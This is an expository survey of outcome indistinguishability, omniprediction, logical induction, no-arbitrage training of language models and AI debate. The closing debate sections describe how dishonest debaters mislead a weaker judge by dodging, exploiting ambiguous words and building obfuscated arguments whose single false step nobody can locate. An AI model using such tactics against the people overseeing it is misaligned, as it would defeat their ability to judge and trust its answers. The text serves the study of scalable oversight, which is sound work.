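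1. The critic for the lowest block counts the triangles itself, which takes about n³ steps. A predictor can withstand this critic only if its predictions for most of the block are nearly right.
2. The critic for the next block has to count 4-cliques. Instead of doing so directly, it takes each point in turn, forms the network of that point's neighbours, and queries the predictor about the triangles there. It adds up the n counts and divides by 4, since each 4-clique has turned up once for each of its points.
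3. Every higher critic does the same with the block below its own.

The rule behind the second step is

j · (number of j-cliques in G) = sum over all points v of (number of (j − 1)-cliques among v's neighbours)

For example, in a network of four points that are all linked to each other, each point has three neighbours, with three links among them. Adding these three links for each of the four points gives 12, and 12/3 = 4 is the number of triangles.

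Each critic thus uses the predictor as a calculator, which the critics below have already forced to be accurate on most networks but not all. A critic that queries it n times will soon get a wrong answer, so the critics use a method that Goldreich and Rothblum published in 2018. It recovers the right count for any network from the counts for a few random ones, even if somewhat under a quarter of those counts are wrong. As a result, the predictor must be right on at least 94% of every block, and errors don't accumulate from one critic to the next.

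A predictor that limits all m critics to an advantage of 1/(100m) must therefore be able to count cliques of size about m. Assuming that counting k-cliques takes time n^Ω(k), the exponent in the predictor's running time grows at least in proportion to m, even though each critic runs in about n³ steps. Against sample-access critics of the same size, a predictor of size roughly n³ · m², up to a constant factor, would be enough. In terms of ε, the lower bound for oracle access is about n^Ω(1/ε) and the upper bound is n^O(1/ε²), so a predictor faster than the upper bound may still be possible.

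One reason to believe the assumption is that an algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than k would refute a standard conjecture about counting the solutions of logical formulas. The best known method treats every clique of k/3 points as a single node and then counts triangles of these nodes with matrix multiplication. It takes about n^(ωk/3) steps, where multiplying two N × N matrices takes about N^ω operations.

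In October 2026, OpenAI published a faster method for matrix multiplication, which Shpilka (2026) explains and makes explicit in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, the company released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, the subject of Maier (2026), *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The earlier record was about 2.37, so the exponent for counting k-cliques falls from about 0.79k to 0.75k. For 12-cliques, the running time falls from about n^9.5 to n⁹.

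An exponent of 0.75k does not refute the assumption, because it is still proportional to k. Even ω = 2, the value many researchers expected, would only have lowered the exponent to 0.67k. Dwork and colleagues also derive a sharper lower bound from the conjecture that the known counting method is the best possible. That conjecture is stated in terms of ω, so the new value can be substituted directly.

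A second version of the ladder needs only the milder assumption that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory have no efficient randomised algorithm. It shows that, for some classes of polynomial-time critics, no polynomial-time predictor works. However, the advantage that the predictor must prevent shrinks as records get longer, and the outcomes in the world this version uses are infeasible to compute.

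### Two lessons for auditors

Courts in the United States often use programs that score a defendant's risk. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at the very least be able to query these programs, because queries allow much stronger tests than past predictions alone, with the same computing time. The theorem gives better support for the claim that queries help than for the claim that they help a lot. It concerns an artificial world of networks, and nobody has shown how much more queries would reveal about an actual risk score. The critics on the ladder also depend on a predictor that is already right about easier cases, so they would learn nothing from querying a program that always answers 1/2.

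The other lesson is that a wrong model can pass every efficient inspection, including inspection of its code. When outcomes are certain but unpredictable, the model's whole program is a single instruction to return 1/2. The board can read all of it and still have no efficient way to find out that every prediction is wrong.

Better data, such as a new kind of scan, might separate the patients who will survive from those who won't, and a critic with access to it would refute the old predictor at once. The developers can then add the scan to the records, enlarge the class of critics and restart the loop from the existing predictor. Each correction still brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so the limit on the total number of corrections still applies, however often the records improve.

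### What a decision maker gains

If a prediction can be wrong about everyone, it isn't obvious why anybody should act on it. One answer is *omniprediction*, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022. Suppose a follow-up visit costs a hospital 100 dollars. If a missed complication costs 1,000 dollars, the hospital should visit every patient whose risk is above 10%. If a missed complication costs only 150 dollars, it should visit only those above two thirds. Normally each pair of costs might call for its own trained model. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that serves all of them. For every loss function ℓ in a family and every decision rule c in a benchmark class,

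average of ℓ(y, best action given p(x)) ≤ average of ℓ(y, c(x)) + ε

where x is the record, y the outcome, and "best action" means the action that would minimise the expected loss if p(x) were the true probability.

*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this follows from outcome indistinguishability. A critic can compute how much more a rule in the benchmark class loses than someone who acts on the predictions. On model-made outcomes, this difference can't be negative on average, because the predictions are the true probabilities and acting on them is optimal. If the critic's average is nearly the same on real outcomes, it can't be far below zero there either, so no rule in the class does much better than acting on the predictions. *Loss outcome indistinguishability* requires the two averages to be close for every critic of this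 form.

The benefit, like the rest of the guarantee, is relative to the benchmark. Suppose half of all patients are certain to have a complication, but no efficient rule can tell which half, so each patient gets a prediction of 1/2. If a visit costs 100 dollars and a missed complication costs 1,000, the hospital visits everyone and pays 100 dollars per patient. No efficient rule does noticeably better, but someone who knew which patients would have complications would visit only those and pay an average of 50 dollars per patient.

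Omniprediction is much weaker than outcome indistinguishability, and an omnipredictor need not even get the overall average right. In a counterexample by Casacuberta and colleagues, each record is a random string of bits and the outcome is 1 when the number of ones is odd. The benchmark rules read only one bit, which gives no information about the outcome, so a prediction of 1/2 for everyone is an omnipredictor. Raising the prediction to 1 for every record whose outcome is 1, and leaving the rest at 1/2, gives another omnipredictor, because moving a prediction towards the truth never increases the expected loss of the person who acts on it. But the new predictor's average prediction is 3/4, while only half of the outcomes are 1. Similar examples exist whenever some yes-or-no function is hard enough for the benchmark class to approximate.

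The difference matters to a hospital that has to plan a budget. Suppose an outcome of 1 is a complication, and a missed one costs 150 dollars. With the lopsided predictor, the hospital visits the half of its patients with a prediction of 1 and actually pays 50 dollars per patient. Under the best one-bit rule, which is to visit nobody, it would pay 75. But someone who took the predictions at face value would expect half of the unvisited patients to have complications and would budget 87.50 per patient, which is 37.50 too much.

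Loss outcome indistinguishability rules out this kind of error. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, it is equivalent to multi-accuracy together with a form of overall calibration, each tailored to the loss functions. Their proof relies on a *neutral action*, one whose loss is the same whatever the outcome. Here a visit is a neutral action because it always costs 100 dollars. Compared with visiting everyone, the lopsided predictor actually saves 50 dollars per patient, but on model-made outcomes it saves only 12.50. Since a visit costs the same in both cases, the whole discrepancy comes from error in the predictor's estimate of its own losses, and a critic can detect it.

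The stronger guarantees also differ in how much data they need. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that about log|A|/ε² records suffice for outcome indistinguishability with sample access, where |A| is the number of critics, and that the rate for omniprediction is similar. Multicalibration needs more, about 1/ε³, because it adds up the absolute error over all predicted values. There are about 1/ε possible values, and the error at each can be positive or negative, so catching every pattern of signs takes about 2^(1/ε) critics. The logarithm of that number gives the extra factor of 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, multicalibration needs a million records, while omniprediction needs 10,000.

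Earlier methods achieved the best rate for multicalibration only by randomizing the predictor's output each time it was used. Two people with identical records could then get different predictions, and an auditor who repeated a query could get a different answer. The best earlier method without this randomness needed about 1/ε⁶ records, or a trillion at ε = 0.01.

Fixing a randomized predictor's coin flips in advance does not always preserve its calibration. Noarov and Roth give an example with two equally common records, one that always has outcome 0 and one that always has outcome 1. For the first, the predictor predicts 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. For the second, it does the reverse. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, because outcome 1 occurs in exactly a third of the cases where it predicts 1/3 and two thirds of the cases where it predicts 2/3. But if the coin flips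 are fixed so that each record always gets the same prediction, either 1/3 or 2/3, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

Their solution is to limit the randomness before fixing it. The algorithm first uses part of the data to estimate an interval for each record's average outcome. The interval is narrow for records that appear often and spans 0 to 1 for records that appear rarely. The learner must then keep its predictions close to these intervals. Common records get almost the same prediction on every coin flip, so fixing the flip changes little. Rare records can still have very different possible predictions, but each makes up so little of the population that the errors from fixing their flips largely cancel.

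## Logical induction and traders with limited computing time

*Logical induction* is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Its critics are *traders*, strategies that buy and sell bets on those statements at prices equal to the assigned probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) requires that no trader with limited computing time be able to make unlimited profit at limited risk, and gives an algorithm that meets this requirement.

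### Uncertainty about facts that follow from known ones

We can know which program a computer is running and still be unsure of its output. The output may depend on a coin toss that we didn't watch. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and we haven't had time to work it out. This second kind of doubt is called *logical uncertainty*, and we can remove it by reasoning alone.

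Standard probability theory does not allow doubt about statements that can be proved or refuted. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because every statement implies a theorem. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain about the digit. By the same rule, every statement that the axioms refute must have probability 0. Mathematicians do have doubts about such statements, and they revise them. When Zhang published a bound on the gaps between prime numbers in 2014, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Standard probability theory gave them no way to calculate how much more trust was justified.

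### The market

Garrabrant and colleagues consider a slow process that proves theorems. By day n, it has published a finite set Dₙ of them, and it never withdraws any. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.75 expresses a probability of 75%. The reasoner has to buy or sell shares at the posted price.

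Each day, a trader submits a strategy that turns the prices up to and including that day's into orders. The trader belongs to the class if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so the time allowed grows as the days go by.

To value shares in unsettled statements, the definition uses *plausible worlds*. On day n, these are all the ways of labelling statements true or false that agree with Dₙ and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". In a world W, a trader's worth on day n is

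sum over all trades up to day n of (shares bought) × (W(φ) − price paid)

where W(φ) is 1 if the statement φ is true in W and 0 otherwise, and a sale counts as a negative purchase. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed limit but has no upper limit. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

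For example, suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and from then on its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so the reasoner fails the criterion.

### How the criterion differs from a Dutch book argument

Ramsey and de Finetti defended the laws of probability with a similar idea in the 1930s. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets on which the reasoner is certain to lose. If a reasoner prices both a statement and its negation at $0.60, a bookmaker can sell it one share of each for $1.20 and pay out exactly $1. A reasoner is safe from every Dutch book only if its prices obey the laws of probability.

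Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, point out that this standard is too strict for any real reasoner. Meeting it would require knowing every logical fact, because a bookmaker can exploit any one that the reasoner doesn't know. If the reasoner prices "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" at 0.10 and the statement is true, anyone who has computed the digit can buy for 10 cents and collect a dollar.

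Logical induction relaxes the Dutch book standard by limiting the bookmakers to polynomial time and tolerating any finite loss. It is stricter in one respect, because a Dutch book has to pay off in every possible world, whereas a trader can exploit the reasoner with gains in some worlds that nobody has yet ruled out. Suppose the price of a statement falls towards zero although the axioms do not refute it. A trader can buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, and never spend more than $1 in total. The number of shares grows without limit, and there is always a plausible world in which every share pays $1. So a logical inductor's price for such a statement can't go to zero.

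### One trader's profit

Suppose a new statement comes up every day, about 10% of these statements are true, and nobody has a quick way to tell which. The reasoner prices a share in each statement at $0.05, and the share pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader that buys one share a day spends $50 over 1,000 days and collects about $100, for a profit of about $50, give or take $10. That profit alone doesn't violate the criterion, but at an average gain of 5 cents a day the total would grow without limit, so a reasoner that kept these prices forever would not be a logical inductor.

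The trader needs two refinements, one of which deals with delays in the proofs. If every statement takes 100 days to settle, the trader has about 100 unsettled shares at any time and could lose $5 on them, which is a limited risk. But if the delays keep growing, so does the possible loss. The trader in the proof by Garrabrant and colleagues therefore never holds more than one unsettled share. With a delay of 100 days, it makes only about ten purchases in 1,000 days, for an expected gain of 50 cents. Its profit grows a hundred times more slowly but still has no limit.

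The size of an order must also change continuously with the price. The trader might buy a full share below 0.06, nothing above 0.08, and part of a share in between, such as half at 0.07. A similar trader can sell when the price is above 0.10. To withstand both kinds of trader, however close their thresholds are to 0.10, the reasoner has to let its prices for these statements approach 0.10.

The same argument covers any pattern that a polynomial-time program can describe, because a trader that uses the pattern will profit for as long as the prices don't reflect it. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no single proof shows this for all inputs. The statement "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but proving it means running the program, which may take until day 2ⁿ. A trader can buy the statement on day n whenever its price is below 0.90, wait for the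 proof, and gain at least 10 cents. The trader must not be able to do this infinitely often, so from some day on the price is never below 0.90. The same is true of every other level below 1, so the price of statement n on day n approaches 1, long before the proof arrives.

Traders can also enforce logical relations without knowing the answers. Suppose the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to $1.20. A trader that sells one share of each collects $1.20 and pays out $1, because exactly one of the three statements is true. The sum of the prices must therefore approach 1, even while the output remains unknown.

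Similar results hold for whether a program ever stops, a question no algorithm can answer in general. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, consider a sequence of programs that a polynomial-time procedure can generate. If all of them stop, the prices for "program n stops" approach 1. If none of them stops, the prices for "program n stops within f(n) steps" approach 0 for any computable function f, however fast it grows.

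### Digits of π

A reasoner who can't work out a distant digit of π should assign a probability of about 10% to that digit being a 7. A polynomial-time trader can compute the nth digit by day n, so Garrabrant and colleagues use digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. With the usual definition, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3.

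"Logical Induction" proves a theorem about sequences of statements that look random to the traders. It considers polynomial-time rules that select infinitely many statements from the sequence and may react continuously to the market's prices. If the share of true statements among those selected approaches the same number p for every such rule, then the price of statement n on day n approaches p. For statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7", p is 0.1, provided that no such rule can pick out places where sevens are more or less common, which nobody has proved. The price of each individual statement still goes to 0 or 1 eventually, once the slow process has settled it.

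Correct prices can look badly calibrated for long periods. Suppose the first statement is that one distant digit is even, the next 10 all repeat this claim for a second digit, the next 100 for a third, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should price every statement at 0.50. If the 100 statements about the third digit are true and the 11 before them are false, 90% of the first 111 statements are true. If the next 1,000 are false, the share drops to 9%. For such sequences, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the average gap between prices and truth returns close to zero infinitely often. If the average gap converges, it converges to zero, and this holds on every subsequence that an efficient rule can select. These subsequences resemble the groups in multicalibration, but the guarantee holds only in the limit.

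### Statements about the reasoner's own prices

Some statements refer to the market itself. Let χₙ be the statement "on day n, the price of χₙ is below 0.50". If the price is below 0.50, the statement is true and a buyer gains; otherwise it is false and a seller gains. A trader that bought below 0.50 and sold otherwise would leave the reasoner with no safe price. Orders must therefore change continuously with the price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must have some price in between at which it does neither.

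A logical inductor's price for χₙ on day n approaches 0.50 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking what probability you assign to the claim "You will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow." Being confident that the claim is true makes it false, and being confident that it is false makes it true. The stable response is a belief so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will report.

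### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues combines all the traders into one and then finds prices that this single trader can't beat:

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. On day n it runs the first n programs and ignores any that fails to produce a valid strategy within its limit. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.
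2. Give them budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm creates a copy that may lose at most b dollars. If a copy with a budget of $5 is already down $4 in some plausible world, and the new order could cost it another $2 there, the algorithm halves the order.
3. Pool the copies into a firm. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^−(k+b). With these weights, all the copies together can lose at most $2. If some trader exploits the reasoner, one of its copies has a budget large enough never to restrict it. The firm then owns a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit, so it exploits the reasoner as well.
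4. Choose prices at which the firm's order for day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The firm's gains over all days then add up to less than $1, so the firm doesn't exploit the reasoner, and neither does any trader.

To see that suitable prices exist, imagine adjusting each price by the firm's order:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price of φ + shares of φ the firm orders at the old prices))

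Since the orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only statements that cost $1 and sells only statements that cost $0, so it can't gain anything. The algorithm tries lists of fractions as prices until it finds one close enough to such a set.

Although the reasoner sees the firm's strategy before setting the day's prices, the list already includes every trader in the class, so no new one can appear later. A single sequence of prices therefore withstands the whole class.

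### How slow the reasoner is

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal". They give no formula for it, and it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. To test a single set of prices, the algorithm checks every way of labelling the traded statements true or false. For 50 statements that is 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, and the algorithm may have to test a huge number of sets of prices.

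A better algorithm could be faster, but if the axioms are strong enough to reason about programs, every logical inductor needs more than polynomial time, which is the traders' limit. Suppose a program could compute the reasoner's prices for day n in polynomial time. A trader could then run it before the market opened to find the price of χₙ, and buy one share if that price was going to be below 0.50 or sell one share otherwise. The continuity requirement would not stop the trader, because its order would be a fixed number. It would gain at least 50 cents on every such statement, and it would limit its risk by holding only one unsettled share at a time.

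A trader from outside the class can do the same to a real logical inductor if it has enough time to compute the prices. It can also profit from statements about the digits of π. If the price of "this digit is a 7" is 0.10, a trader that can compute the digit gains 90 cents by buying when the statement is true, which is a tenth of the time, and 10 cents by selling when it is false. It gains an average of 18 cents per statement, or $180 over 1,000 statements.

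The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that a user can get some protection against stronger traders by taking an inductor built for polynomial-time traders and reading its prices only on days that lie further and further apart. Even exponential-time traders cannot exploit the prices on those days, because polynomial-time traders have by then had just as much computing time.

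### No promise by any given date

The criterion limits each trader's profit to a finite amount, but that amount can be very large. In the construction, all the copies together can lose at most $2 and the firm gains less than $1, so the copy of trader k with budget b can gain up to about 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader on the list with a budget of $10, that limit is about 4 × 10³³ dollars.

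The guarantee about timing is just as weak. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore set every price to zero for the first million days and still meet the criterion, because a trader can gain only a finite amount in that time. By contrast, the loop that achieves outcome indistinguishability has a known maximum number of corrections for each ε.

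Even for a well-behaved inductor, no algorithm can compute, for every theorem and every ε, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. If one could, we could take any statement and search for a proof while checking whether its price misses a deadline. The price of a statement with no proof settles below 1, so it would eventually miss a deadline and we could stop searching. This procedure would decide whether any given statement is provable, which no algorithm can do for axioms strong enough to describe computations.

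The algorithm also cannot focus on a question its user cares about, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal and leave open whether a small market of fast traders, with approximate prices, would work well in practice.

### Countermarkets

The trader that computes prices in advance wins because it can run the reasoner's program. In *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, Svozil (2026) examines this advantage for both traders and markets, where prices need not reflect the truth of anything. Svozil proves that for every deterministic trading program that always returns an exact position, there is a computable sequence of prices on which the program never makes an overall profit. The market runs the trader's program, then lowers the price if the trader holds shares and raises it if the trader has bet on a fall.

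Suppose a price starts at 100 and moves by 10% each round. The trader holds one share in the first round, shorts one share in the second, and does nothing in the third. The price falls to 90, then rises to 99 and 108.9, so the trader loses 10, then 9, or 19 in total. The trader may have unlimited time, as long as it always finishes, because the market takes longer.

If a program generates the prices and they change at every step, a trader that can run this program will profit at every step. A market can also beat a given trader, but no single market can make every trader lose. A trader that always holds a share and one that always bets on a fall, for example, can't both lose on the same move.

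Svozil describes the construction as an exposition of known ideas, not a new impossibility result. The construction explains why logical induction needs both of its restrictions. One sequence of prices can withstand a whole class of traders because it only has to limit their profits, not make them lose money, and because the traders don't have time to compute the prices themselves.

### Training language models against small bets

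Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, applies a much narrower class of traders to language models. These traders can bet on at most k logically related claims, such as a claim and its negation for k = 2, or two premises and their conclusion for k = 3. The model's price for a claim is the probability it gives to an affirmative answer. The model's score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee, whichever claims are true, with a total position of one share. For fixed k, a program can check this in polynomial time, whereas checking full consistency is NP-complete. Dragonevskiy proposes the score as a measure of how well a model understands a vocabulary.

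The paper gives a reason to expect inconsistency even in a perfectly trained model. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, each with a recognizable style. A model that imitates this text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.6 when asked in the first author's style and 0.4 when asked in the second's. A trader that sells one share at 0.6 and buys one at 0.4 gains 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. If the trader's total position is limited to one share, the gain is only 10 cents, although the paper's theorem gives the full 20. More data can't remove the gap, since the imitation is already perfect. To remove it, the training objective has to compare answers to different phrasings of the same question.

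Dragonevskiy ran five preregistered experiments. The first tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their probabilities were nearly consistent within one question format, but bets across formats or on negations could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The profit was highest against the largest model, on facts it was unsure of.

In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy penalized the model for the profit of the best possible trader, which reduced the profit from negation bets about a hundredfold. The improvement carried over to a more complex pattern not used in training, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's prediction that training at one level should not help at the next. However, half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. For instance, if a model gives every claim a probability of 1/2, traders can't profit from bets on negations and rephrasings, but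 the model gives the user no information.

The third experiment added a term that rewards calibration, and the method then met all the preregistered criteria with no loss of accuracy on the task. The fourth replaced the exact trader with a learned one, which found profitable bets on its own, and the benefits carried over in part to a model with 7 billion parameters. The fifth removed the trader to measure the effect of calibration alone. Calibration accounted for a factor of about 2.4 on negation bets, while the improvement across formats came from the trader. The method also worked on a second family of models and on a phrasing of negation that was absent from training.

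Unlike the logical induction criterion, this score applies to a model as it is today, but it measures only consistency. If a model gives a false claim a probability of 1 and its negation a probability of 0, a trader who must profit whether or not the claim is true cannot exploit the error. At 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found that almost perfect consistency came with almost total confidence on most questions, and concluded that part of this consistency was not real calibration. The training also did not correct factual errors. In logical induction, the slow process eventually proves or refutes many of the statements, so a trader can profit from confident mistakes as well as from inconsistent prices.

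### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) suggests one way an agent could use them. Two AI agents that can read each other's source code may each want to know whether the other will cooperate, and one may have to act before it can prove anything about the other. The probability the inductor assigns to "the other program cooperates" would give that agent a degree of confidence in the meantime.

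*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to choices. Its *bounded rational inductive agent* faces an endless series of decisions. In place of traders, there is a class of efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which outputs a recommended option and a predicted reward. The agent must not overestimate its own rewards in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the rewards fall short of the predictions. Suppose the agent can choose each day between 8 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a digit of π too distant to compute in time is a 7. If no hypothesis in the class can distinguish the digits from random ones, the agent comes to value the ticket at 10 cents and prefers it. The theory also covers games in which the other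 players predict the agent's choice.

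## AI debate and the problem of obfuscated arguments

*AI debate* is a method of supervision in which two AI models argue about the answer to a question and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides who wins. Each debater acts as the critic of the other's answer. A critic that sees a mistake has to convince the judge of it, because there may never be an independent proof to settle the question, as there eventually is for many of the traders' bets in logical induction.

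Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and copies of the same model can play both sides in training. The hope is that honesty becomes the best strategy. This depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

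"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob advise someone on a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each picks the strongest reply to the last statement, rather than listing all the merits of both places, until they reach a statement the judge can assess. If Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it, so a short exchange between strong debaters is evidence about the many arguments nobody made.

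### What unlimited debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues measured the potential of debate against *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle only problems solvable in polynomial time. If one debater supplies evidence, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Each further round of replies extends the range of problems the judge can settle. The paper's main theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer, provided both debaters play perfectly.

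The proof relies on repeatedly dividing a claim until the judge can check what is left. Suppose Alice claims that there are 9 prime numbers up to 20, when there are really 8:

1. Alice must say how the 9 primes are divided between the two halves of the range. She claims 5 up to 10, and 4 from 11 to 20.
2. Bob knows that the second count is right (11, 13, 17 and 19), so he challenges the first. Alice divides it into 3 primes up to 5 and 2 from 6 to 10.
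3. Bob challenges the 2. Alice claims one prime from 6 to 8 and one from 9 to 10.
4. Bob challenges the last count, and Alice has to name the prime. She says 9. The judge sees that 9 = 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

At each step the judge checks only that the parts add up to the total. If they do, a wrong total means at least one part is wrong, so Bob always has something to challenge. If Alice had started with 8, she could have given correct counts throughout.

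For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, this debate takes about 1,000 rounds, and the judge only has to do simple sums and test whether one number is prime. The same method works for any long computation that has no random steps. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

### What the assumption of unlimited power hides

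The theorem guarantees that a winning reply to every false claim exists, but assumes that the honest debater can find that reply. To refute a false count of the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need more than 10¹⁵⁰ steps to count the whole range. They describe their complexity results only as analogies and do not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

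They also warn that the debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger liar might make claims that its opponent cannot refute. Using the same model on both sides solves this problem, but equal strength is not enough if constructing a false argument takes less computation than finding its flaw. Chen and colleagues also see a weakness in assuming that one of the two models is truthful.

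### Experiments with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the experiments in *Writeup*. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a wrong one. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading.

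Free-text debates did not work reliably, even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. The team therefore made each round focus on one disputed claim from the previous round, and the winner of the last round won the debate.

Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its "displacement" increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together do not. The debater could defend the first step using one meaning and the second step using the other.

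To prevent this, the team introduced *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made a particular statement. The copy does not know which step was later challenged, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. Developers can copy an AI model in this way. For human debaters, the team proposed questioning a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate. When debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends the range of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems where the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long.

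### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often produce *obfuscated arguments*, even with cross-examination. Both sides know that such an argument contains a flaw, but neither can feasibly locate it.

A simple version uses only logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement F. She picks another statement, A, that seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

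- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose Alice defends a false statement F with two claims, "A or F is true" and "if A is true, then F is true", where Bob doesn't know whether A is true. Together the claims prove F, so one of them must be false. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. Bob knows that F is false but can't tell which claim to challenge. Alice can then defend each claim with two more in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten levels she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. If Bob picks one at random, he has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

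Physics arguments were built in a similar way. The dishonest debater looked for a supporting claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and had about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater then defended that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater was either defending something true or relying on so many plausible falsehoods that the wrong answer was easy to support. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied, and finding the flaw required going through every step. According to a reply under their post, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

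The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. Two honest physics arguments in the write-up each reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. If each of 30 independent steps has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%. A dishonest critic can therefore say of a correct argument what an honest critic says of an obfuscated one, that it probably contains a mistake but the critic can't locate it.

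If the judge requires critics to locate the mistake, obfuscated arguments win and the debate is not sound. If the judge accepts general doubt, long but correct arguments lose and the debate lacks *completeness*, the property that true claims can win. Random checks, like those of the conference schedule, are likely to miss a single fatal error, so they help only when an argument would still hold with a few errors in it.

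### Numbers that are not prime

Factoring gives a cleaner example, in which both debaters can be sure that a flaw exists. Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. A number that is not prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93. So Alice divides the numbers from 2 to 92 into seven intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor:

2–14, 15–27, 28–40, 41–53, 54–66, 67–79, 80–92

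Six of the seven claims are true. The last is false, because 8,633 = 89 × 97. Bob has to challenge that one and then choose correctly each time Alice divides it further, until only 89 is left. With such a small number, he can try every division.

Now suppose the number has 617 digits and is the product of two primes of about equal length. Both debaters can still show that it is *composite* (not prime) with the fast Miller–Rabin test. The test builds on the fact that 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime p other than 2. For example, 2¹⁴ = 16,384 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, so 15 cannot be prime. The calculation proves this without revealing that the factors are 3 and 5.

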